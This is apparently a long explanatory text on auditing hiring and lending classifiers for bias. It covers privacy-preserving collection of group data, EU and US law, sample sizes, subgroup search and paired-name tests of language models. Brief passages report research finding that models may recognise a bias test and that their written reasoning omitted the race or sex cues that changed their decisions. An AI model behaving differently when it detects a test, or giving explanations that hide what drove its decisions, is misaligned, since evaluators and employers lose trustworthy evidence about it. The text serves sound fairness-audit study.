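A company may be able to measure its error rates for each group without knowing which group anyone belongs to. It can send its decisions to a trusted third party that holds the group data, such as a national statistics office. The third party matches the records and returns only totals, for instance that the screener selected 200 of the 1,000 applicants from group B. The totals are as accurate as the third party's records, and no recruiter can look up an applicant's ethnicity. However, a trustworthy body must already hold the data and be willing to do the work, and a leak there could expose far more people than a leak at one company.

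With secure computation, no single body needs to hold the answers. In a simple version, each of the 2,000 applicants has a secret answer, 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The applicant's device picks a random number from 0 to 9,999 and sends it to an auditor. It then sends the company the number that makes the two add up to the secret answer, with the count starting again from 0 after 9,999. An applicant from group B might send 3,631 to the auditor and 6,370 to the company, which add up to 10,001 and so count as 1.

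Each number is random and reveals nothing on its own. To find out how many of the 700 selected applicants came from group B, the company adds up its numbers for all 700, and the auditor does the same. Together the two sums give 200. The result is exact if people answered truthfully, and neither side learns an individual answer unless the two collude.

Meta announced a scheme of this kind for Instagram in 2022. The polling firm YouGov asked a sample of American users about their race, and several outside institutions each held part of the encrypted answers. Such schemes take more organising than storing the answers in a spreadsheet, and they do not correct for people who decline to answer or answer falsely.

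### Differential privacy and small groups

Exact totals can still reveal a person's group. If the number of selected applicants from group B was 41 on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, and the company selected only one person in between, it knows that person is in group B.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results S:

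P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less any result can depend on one person. Including someone's record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by up to 2.7 when ε = 1.

A statistician can publish a count in this way by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, using a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 1.4/ε people, or 14 people when ε = 0.1. The noise has the same spread for every group, so it distorts rates more in small groups. An error of 14 in the number of wrongly rejected applicants shifts the false negative rate by 0.3 percentage points in a group with 5,000 qualified members, but by 7 points in group B, which has 200. For a subgroup with 20 qualified members, say older women from group B, the published rate would be useless. Raising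 ε to 1 cuts the noise to a tenth but weakens everyone's privacy protection.

People can also add the noise themselves, before anyone collects their answers. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide the answer. A quarter of the answers are then wrong on average, but no answer proves anything about the person who gave it. Unlike BISG's mistakes, these are random and have a known rate, so a tester can correct the measured gap for them. The correction makes the estimate less precise, again most of all for small groups.

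Developers also apply differential privacy when they train a classifier, so that the finished model reveals little about the people in its data. The usual method limits how much any one record can change the model's weights and adds noise to each change. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that this reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. A model that classified people's sex from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. Models tend to fit records from small groups badly, so those records would otherwise change the weights a lot, and the limit reduces those changes.

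Later results on training with differential privacy are more encouraging. In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2023), Mangold and colleagues proved that, for certain types of model, the effect of privacy on fairness gaps shrinks as the training data grow. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada and colleagues started from large pre-trained models and added privacy only when adapting them to medical images. Their classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than classifiers trained without privacy. So a developer can often avoid the harm that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, at least with plenty of data or a good model to start from. These approaches don't help when publishing error rates for a group of 20, because the noise must be large enough to hide any one person in the group.

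### What EU law permits

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process special category data, which include data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes, so a European company can test its screener for gaps by age or sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It can't avoid Article 9 by guessing people's ethnicity, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

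One exception to Article 9 is explicit consent, though a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Another covers processing that a law allows for reasons of substantial public interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, provides such a law for bias testing by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. It has been in force since July 2026.

The AI Act already allowed providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to use special category data to look for bias in high-risk systems. Article 4a carries over that permission and extends it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. An employer that buys a screener can therefore rely on it too. Using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For organisations that the Omnibus added, the bias must also be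 likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access strictly.
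- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition is hard to apply. Synthetic data describe invented people whom a program generates to resemble real ones, but the program can reproduce the real link between ethnicity and rejection only if somebody has already given it data on both. Anonymised data work well for large groups, but in a small group a job title and a postcode may be enough to identify somebody. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that recruiters ask whether they have tried synthetic or anonymised data first and, if not, justify the need for real personal data.

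The ban on access by other parties protects people from having their data passed around, but on a strict reading it also stops an employer from giving the data to an independent auditor. The same guide for recruiters includes the question of whether cloud storage and testing environments prevent outside access. Secure computation might satisfy the condition, because no outsider sees a readable answer, but the article doesn't address it. The European Commission and the data protection authorities have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, these will cover bias detection.

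Article 4a does not create a general duty to look for bias, and it explicitly rules out such a duty for deployers and for providers of systems that are not high-risk. Article 10 of the AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The Omnibus postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, providers may rely on the permission in Article 4a to prepare.

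### What European regulators and disability groups objected to

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), both supported a wider permission in principle and acknowledged that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the testing does. But they wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard, which the Commission's draft had weakened to "necessary". They also asked lawmakers to limit the permission for systems outside the high-risk class to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and to give examples of such cases.

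Lawmakers accepted much of this. The final text restores the strict necessity requirement and gives one example, programs that score applications for public permits or licences. It does not specify how serious the likely harm must be, so a company with a fairly trivial system might still argue that it qualifies.

The European Disability Forum (EDF), which speaks for organisations of disabled people, had more basic objections. In a briefing written before the law's final adoption, EDF (2026) complained that companies could use data about someone's disability without asking for consent. Companies would also largely judge for themselves whether they needed the data and had kept within the limits. EDF adds that a ban on re-use achieves little if nobody checks, and reports that European networks of equality and human rights bodies fear the law will make mass collection of sensitive data normal.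 More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted lawmakers to exclude children's data, but Article 4a does not exclude it.

The complaint about self-policing is strong because Article 4a requires a company to write down its reasons but not to get approval first. Data protection authorities can demand those records afterwards, so the safeguard depends on how often they do.

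EDF also worries that companies will take disabled people's data without paying for it. Developers need voice recordings to make speech recognition work for people with atypical speech, and sign-language systems need recordings of signers' faces and movements. A company needs to know whether someone is disabled to measure a gap between groups, but it may want the recordings to improve a product it sells. Because Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, a company could try to rely on it for both kinds of data. EDF's demand for consent and fair terms is strongest for the recordings.

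### Lending and hiring in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, and its rules differ by sector. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception. As Xin and colleagues explain, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity. The same bank may therefore have to record the race of mortgage applicants while being forbidden to ask car loan applicants about theirs.

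That is why American regulators came to rely on BISG. The CFPB used inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify actions with such large legal and financial consequences. The arithmetic above supports their concern, but the same errors can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

Employment rules, by contrast, have tended to favor collecting data on race and sex. Private employers with at least 100 employees have for decades had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC, and federal guidelines from 1978 call for records of how hiring procedures affect applicants by race and sex. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines may give employers less reason to keep such records, though workers can still sue under Title VII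 and would need the figures. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer, much as lending rules restrict car lenders from asking about race.

### Whether anyone should hold the data

People have good historical reasons to distrust records of protected traits. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials compiled population registers for ordinary administration that listed residents' religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. An organisation that makes a promise about how it will use its data could break it, as could a later government or a new owner. The people with most to lose from exposure, such as members of a persecuted religion or gay employees in a hostile workplace, often belong to the groups that a bias test is meant to protect.

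Collection also forces people into categories that someone else drew up. The CFPB's version of BISG uses six. It counts anyone who reports being Hispanic as Hispanic only, whatever their race, and puts people with several races into one multiracial group, which it identifies little better than chance. A category can also be too broad. If a screener treats applicants of Chinese origin well and those of Hmong origin badly, a test that counts both as Asian may find nothing. Finer categories would reveal the difference, but they contain fewer people, who are easier to identify. People whose race is inferred may not know they have been classified, so they have no chance to correct a mistake.

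However, without a record of who belongs to which group, nobody can prove that the groups are treated differently. A rejected applicant who suspects indirect discrimination has to show that the screener selects fewer people like her, which she can't do with only her own rejection letter. The Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021) describes this problem with American credit records, which do not include race. The omission has made it harder to challenge employers who screen job applicants by their credit history. Refusing to collect group data therefore protects people from one kind of harm, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect and so protects the companies responsible for it.

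The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Most of the dangers come from a permanent file that links names to traits, but a bias test needs only each group's selection rate. If one group is selected 50% of the time and another 20%, a survey of 200 typical members of each would usually measure the gap to within about 9 points of the true 30, which is easily enough to show that the gap exists. A company can run such a survey and have a third party compute the rates and delete the answers. The case for collecting group data is strong when a company does it this way, and much weaker when it wants to keep everyone's ethnicity on file in case it proves useful.

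Detecting small gaps, or gaps in small groups, takes more data, and here measuring bias does conflict with protecting privacy. A test that can detect a 3-point gap among disabled applicants may need answers from thousands of them, and no privacy technique reduces that number. The people concerned have the best claim to decide whether the test is worth the privacy risk, which is a reason to take EDF's point about consent seriously even where the law doesn't require consent.

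Permission to use this data also does little to make a reluctant company test for bias. A company that suspects its screener discriminates has a motive not to test it, because measuring a gap creates evidence that a plaintiff could use. Article 4a removes one excuse, that privacy law forbids the test, but an employer that merely uses a screener can still decline to test it.

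## Testing a classifier for bias

Once an employer has chosen a measure and a tolerance and obtained group data, it can test its screener. It estimates the gap between groups from a sample of people and calculates how far off that estimate could be by chance.

### The test step by step

The tester first draws a test set of people like those the screener will assess. None of them should come from the training data, because a program usually makes fewer errors on cases it has learned from. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests sampling at random within each group, so that a small group contributes enough people. The tester then runs the screener on the test set and calculates the measure for each group.

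Suppose the measure is the false negative rate, the tolerance is 3 percentage points, and the test set has 200 qualified applicants from each group. The screener rejects 20 of them in group A and 30 in group B. The rates are 10% and 15%, so the gap is 5 points. A different 400 people would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one sample to the next:

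√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 3.3 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap, here from −1.5 to 11.5 points. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap.

The tester compares this interval with the tolerance. The gap would be too large if the whole interval lay above 3 points, and acceptable if it lay entirely between −3 and 3 points. An interval from −1.5 to 11.5 supports neither conclusion, so the tester needs data from more people.

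This test also relies on records of who was qualified, which a test of selection rates doesn't need. Employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done.

### How many people a test needs

A tester can calculate the necessary sample in advance. By convention, a test should report a gap that doesn't exist no more than 5% of the time (the 5% level) and detect a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates, the number of actual positives needed in each group is:

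n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a 10% rate from a 15% rate, the tester needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 actual positives per group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and 20% of its members are qualified, one applicant in 100 is a qualified member of that group, so the tester needs about 68,000 applicants to find 680. A company with 10,000 applicants a year would have to wait almost seven years.

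| False negative rates to tell apart | Actual positives needed per group | Applicants needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 20,000 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | about 68,000 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 | about 380,000 |

These figures are for a tolerance of zero. With a tolerance of 2 points, the tester has to show that a 5-point gap is larger than 2 points. That leaves a difference of only 3 points to detect, which takes about 1,900 actual positives per group. Comparing selection rates takes fewer people because every applicant counts toward the sample. In Singh and colleagues' example using US census data on income, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

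Many real data sets are much too small to test for bias reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' medical risks, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap between groups takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its data was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test set, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

### Why "no significant gap" does not mean fair

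With 200 qualified applicants from each group, a test would detect a real difference between rates of 10% and 15% only about a third of the time. With 50 from each, it would detect it about one time in eight. A company that runs such a test and announces that it found no significant gap has learned very little about its screener, and it could have made that result more likely by testing fewer people.

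In a very small group, no result can be statistically significant. If a screener rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a four-person subgroup about 6% of the time by chance, so even a 100% rejection rate would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result has to be at each group size before it counts as evidence.

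Part of the problem is who has the burden of proof. An ordinary test presumes that the classifier is fair until the data contradict it. The reverse test presumes that the gap exceeds the tolerance until the data show otherwise. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls these the optimist's and the pessimist's models, and shows that neither presumption is easy to overturn with very few people. Singh and colleagues think the ordinary test suits outside auditors, who want to establish that a model is unfair, while a company's own testers may prefer the reverse test because it lets them conclude that the model is fair. The reverse test also removes the advantage of a small sample, so it is the better rule for any company that wants to advertise its screener as unbiased.

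### Gaps that averages hide

Even a large sample can mislead if the tester combines cases that should be analyzed separately. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The classifier selects 60 from A and 40 from B for the first job, and 40 from A and 60 from B for the second. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 50%, which hides the gap of 20 percentage points in each job.

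Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real hiring. They analyzed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used screening algorithms from the same vendor. Earlier studies had pooled the vendor's data and found little adverse impact, the US legal term for a selection rate that is substantially lower for one group. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

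*AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the platform as pymetrics, now owned by Harver. About 29,000 more applications from Asian applicants would have advanced if their selection rate for each position had matched that of the most-selected racial group.

Testing one trait at a time can also miss gaps between combinations of traits. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that selects every Black man and every white woman and rejects everybody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it selects half of each race and half of each sex. Separate tests by race and by sex would find no gap, even though the classifier selects no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts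 to favour one party. It can happen without intent to deceive. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common methods for reducing bias often satisfied a fairness criterion for the main groups while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of them.

### Programs that search for harmed subgroups

A tester can check a few combinations by hand, but ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues therefore designed an auditor, a program that searches for the worst-treated subgroup without checking each one. To compare selection rates, it works roughly as follows:

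1. List each person's protected traits and the classifier's decision, and leave out all other variables.
2. Train a second program to predict the decision from the protected traits alone.
3. If the second program does better than always guessing the more common decision, take the people it expects the classifier to reject as a suspect subgroup.
4. Multiply that subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and report the subgroup if the product exceeds a limit set in advance.

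In the gerrymandering example, a good second program would learn that the classifier rejects Black women and white men. Together they make up half the population, and their selection rate is 0%, compared with 50% overall. Multiplying their share of the population by the gap in selection rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To compare false positive rates instead, the tester runs the same procedure on actual negatives only.

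Multiplying the gap in selection rates by the subgroup's size keeps the test from flagging gaps that affect only a handful of people, but it also makes harm to small groups easy to overlook. If a classifier selects half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the product is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A subgroup containing half the applicants would get the same score if its selection rate were one percentage point below average.

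The search can also miss large subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in computer science, that no fast algorithm can find the unfair subgroup in every case, even when simple rules define the subgroups. Ordinary learning methods often find it in practice, but when they find nothing, the second program may have been too simple. A linear regression that gives race and sex one weight each would find nothing in the gerrymandering example, because neither trait alone is related to the decision.

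Multicalibration applies a similar idea to scores. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every large subgroup from a specified collection, which may contain a great many overlapping subgroups. An algorithm can check and repair the scores. For instance, it looks at all older women with a score of about 0.7. If only 55% of them turn out to have the outcome, it lowers their scores to 0.55 and moves on to the next subgroup and score. Since subgroups overlap, correcting one can introduce errors in another, so the algorithm repeats its checks until no large error remains. It eventually stops, because each correction brings the scores closer to the recorded outcomes overall. But multicalibrated scores can still produce very different selection rates and error rates across groups, for the same reasons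 that ordinary calibrated scores can.

Slice-finding tools search all recorded variables, not only protected traits. A typical tool first looks for single conditions, such as "has a career gap" or "lives outside a city", under which the classifier makes unusually many errors. It then adds a second condition, and perhaps a third, as long as enough people meet all of them. The results are easy to read, but a slice with many errors may have nothing to do with a protected trait, and the tool will miss a harmed group that no short list of conditions describes.

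### Clustering without group data

Some tools can search for bias even when nobody has recorded protected traits. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, offers one that sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for clusters that the classifier treats differently. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* describes a test of the tool on a system that the Dutch education agency DUO used from 2012 to 2023. DUO gave larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and the system scored how likely students were to have claimed this falsely. It used fixed rules based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home.

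The researchers chose the share of students marked "high risk" as their measure because DUO had checked the true living situation of only 3,179 students. They set aside a fifth of the records. The tool put the rest into one cluster, split it in two by similarity, and then repeatedly split whichever cluster had the most variation in the measure, as long as both parts stayed large enough. The researchers then assigned each record they had set aside to its nearest cluster and tested whether the measure differed between clusters in those records.

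For 2014, the tool found three clusters among 214,599 students. The system marked 50% of students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Students in that cluster were more likely to be in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Based on totals from the national statistics office, an estimated 41% of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other clusters. The Dutch government has apologised for the system's indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

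The tool clearly found the students whom DUO's system singled out, but this was a fairly easy case. It clustered students by the same three characteristics that the system used to score them, so anyone who read the scoring rules could have predicted much of the result. The link to migration background came from the statistics office's totals. Without them, the researchers would have known only that the system often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, and somebody would still have had to suspect the link. The tool would also miss a harmed group whose members are spread evenly across the clusters.

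### False alarms

Checking more subgroups raises the risk of a false alarm. If a classifier treats everybody alike and a tester checks 120 subgroups at the 5% level, about 120 × 0.05 = 6 of them will show a significant gap by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is above 99%, so a tester who reports only the worst subgroup will almost always report a significant gap even though the classifier is unbiased.

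The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than about 0.04% of the time. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate requires about 1,660 actual positives per group, up from about 680 without the correction.

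It is often better to search for suspect subgroups in one part of the data and test only the worst few on the rest. Testing on separate records matters because a subgroup can look bad in the searched records by chance. In simulations with no real differences between clusters, Algorithm Audit's tool still found substantial differences when researchers measured them on the records used to form the clusters, but not on fresh records. However, splitting the data leaves fewer people to test in each subgroup. If one fifth of the data is set aside for testing, a subgroup of 40 people will have only about eight in that portion.

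### Changing only the name

A paired test avoids many of these difficulties. The tester gives the classifier two versions of the same application that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. The test requires neither group data nor recorded outcomes, and the tester can create as many pairs as the budget allows.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models, which some employers use to screen CVs.

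*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 large language models on pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level job advertisements in the United States. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name, and decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer don't affect the gap in interview rates, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

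None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a Bonferroni correction. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though they tested only one older model.

### Why the results for language models disagree

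Small changes to the task can create or remove a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models CVs with different names and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because some models also favoured applicants who mentioned a historically Black college. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for CVs where changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision, so an employer can't rely on reading a model's explanations to find bias.

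More recent models may do better. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and those of other groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

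That interval is narrow enough to be evidence that any average gap in this task is small. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check that their test could find them. It recovered the large ones well but not the smallest. Their results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, because an average over five models can be near zero even if one model has a gap. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' study.

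A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test for bias or fairness. But they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so they may have tied the applications because they were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applicants with different qualifications, which the models seldom recognised as a test. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any difference by race they measured.

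The result also depends on what the tester asks for. Keita and colleagues asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries. They started with 2,484 anonymous CVs and made twelve versions of each, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. When they told the models to consider the entire profile, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all five models, whether the prompt specified an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. But besides different names and pronouns, the men's CVs used words such as "technical lead" and the women's used words such as "people manager". When Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately, male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested, and male names, titles and pronouns raised it in four. Part of the gap therefore came from how the CVs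 described people, which a test that changes only names would miss.

Averages can also hide gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

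Even if one of these studies includes its model, an employer has to test the model for bias with its own instructions, job descriptions and output format, and test again when any of them changes.

### Passing a test and still producing unequal results

Even a well-designed paired test can't detect a proxy that differs between groups in real life, because it changes only the signal of group membership and keeps everything else the same. If a screener gives extra points for a famous university, changing the name on a CV has no effect on the score. The screener passes the test, but a group with fewer graduates of famous universities still gets fewer interviews. Paired tests are therefore good at finding direct discrimination but often miss indirect discrimination. Names also suggest social class as well as race, so a test that changes names can misidentify the cause of a difference in scores.

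A screening program can pass a bias test even if it is bad at choosing candidates. One that selected people at random, for example, would show no bias in a large enough paired test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of eight AI platforms, found that some seemed unbiased only because they could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Employers should therefore test a program's accuracy as well as its bias.

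Comparing selection rates or error rates detects the effects of proxies only in a program's output, and people often act on that output in ways the test doesn't measure. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, for 27 months. For each of 58,765 jobs, a program recommended 100 candidates, and recruiters could use the list or search for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

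| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Program, all 100 recommendations | 0.64 |
| Program, top recommendations only | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |

Testing the program alone would have overstated the gender gap in whom Jobindex contacted. At another company, recruiters might widen the gap instead, for example by ignoring recommendations of women. The comparison is limited because recruiters chose when to use the list and may have skipped it for certain kinds of jobs. The ratios also compare all women and men in the database, regardless of occupation, so they don't show how equally qualified candidates fared.

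A program's test results can change even if the program doesn't. Jobindex never retrained its program during the 27-month study, yet the ratio for its top recommendations rose slowly. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the database had changed. The ratio could also have fallen, so a test result should be treated as valid only for a limited time.

Testing one employer's classifier at a time also misses whether the same applicants are being rejected everywhere. If ten companies each reject half their applicants independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all ten. If the companies all use the same program with the same scores and threshold, half of those people will be rejected by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants in their data were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than they would have been if the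 employers had decided independently.

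## Finding out which part of a gap more data can close

A test can show that a screener rejects qualified applicants from group B more often than those from group A, but not whether a bigger training set would narrow that gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed a way to find out before paying for more data.

Most fairness methods of the time altered the model, by constraining its training or adjusting its decisions afterwards, and often made it less accurate. Chen and colleagues thought this was hard to justify in a hospital, where extra errors can be fatal. They made the first full case for closing gaps by collecting data instead. They counted a prediction as an error when it differed from the recorded outcome, and explicitly set aside the possibility that those outcomes reflect prejudice.

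### Noise, statistical bias and variance

If the company drew a hundred different samples of past employees, all the same size, and trained a new screener on each, the screeners would agree about most applicants but not all.

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available variables. If 70 of every 100 applicants with the same degree, experience and test score are qualified, the best rule marks all 100 as qualified and is wrong about 30. Statistical bias arises when most of the screeners give a different answer from the best rule because their type of model can't fit the pattern. For instance, a weighted sum can't represent a job in which both very short and very long experience count against people. Variance arises when individual screeners differ from the majority, perhaps because their samples happened to include a few unusual employees.

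Chen and colleagues prove that a group's average error is the sum of these parts:

error = noise + statistical bias + variance

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part. Suppose the screener is wrong about 12% of group A and 20% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 10% | 2 points | New variables |
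| Statistical bias | 2% | 3% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 7% | 5 points | More cases |
| Total error | 12% | 20% | 8 points | |

Unlimited training data would remove the variance in both groups and leave a gap of 3 points.

For yes-or-no predictions, variance is subtracted in the sum for applicants where the majority answer is wrong. A screener that departs from that answer is right, so variance reduces the error for those applicants.

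*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) also splits subgroup gaps into "bias" and "variance", but uses these terms for the average and the spread of a single model's errors. Those measures don't show how more data would change a gap.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

More cases reduce variance, provided they come from the same population as the existing ones. The effect of adding records from elsewhere is less predictable. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding patients from other hospitals narrowed the accuracy gap between subgroups at one hospital and widened it at another. A developer can also add cheap cases that have no recorded outcome and use a program to predict the outcomes, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) that these predictions add noise.

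Collecting more cases doesn't remove statistical bias, because the model can still only compute a weighted sum. The company needs a type of model that can fit the pattern in both groups. But flexible models usually have more variance, so they may need more data as well. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose in both groups because each model had fewer people to learn from.

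Noise falls only when the company learns something new about each person. An employer could ask for a sample of work, as in the earlier example of applicants whose university is a poor guide to their ability. Sometimes the company already records a useful variable but lacks its value for many people. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach while meeting a given fairness criterion. On standard data sets, existing fairness methods came close to that limit. When one group's records had more missing values, the limit got worse and the methods became much less effective, so filling in those values would help more than improving the algorithm.

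### When noise is unequal

In the table, the best possible screener would still misclassify 8% of group A and 10% of group B. Chen and colleagues state more generally that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it gets additional information or predicts worse than the best possible rule.

The total gap can be zero only if differences in statistical bias and variance cancel the difference in noise, but the best possible rule has neither statistical bias nor variance. So without new variables, the company could equalize the errors only by adding 2 points of error to group A, for example by deciding some of its cases at random, which wouldn't help anyone in group B. Chen and colleagues argue that most fairness methods make this kind of trade, and that it makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure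 any other variables.

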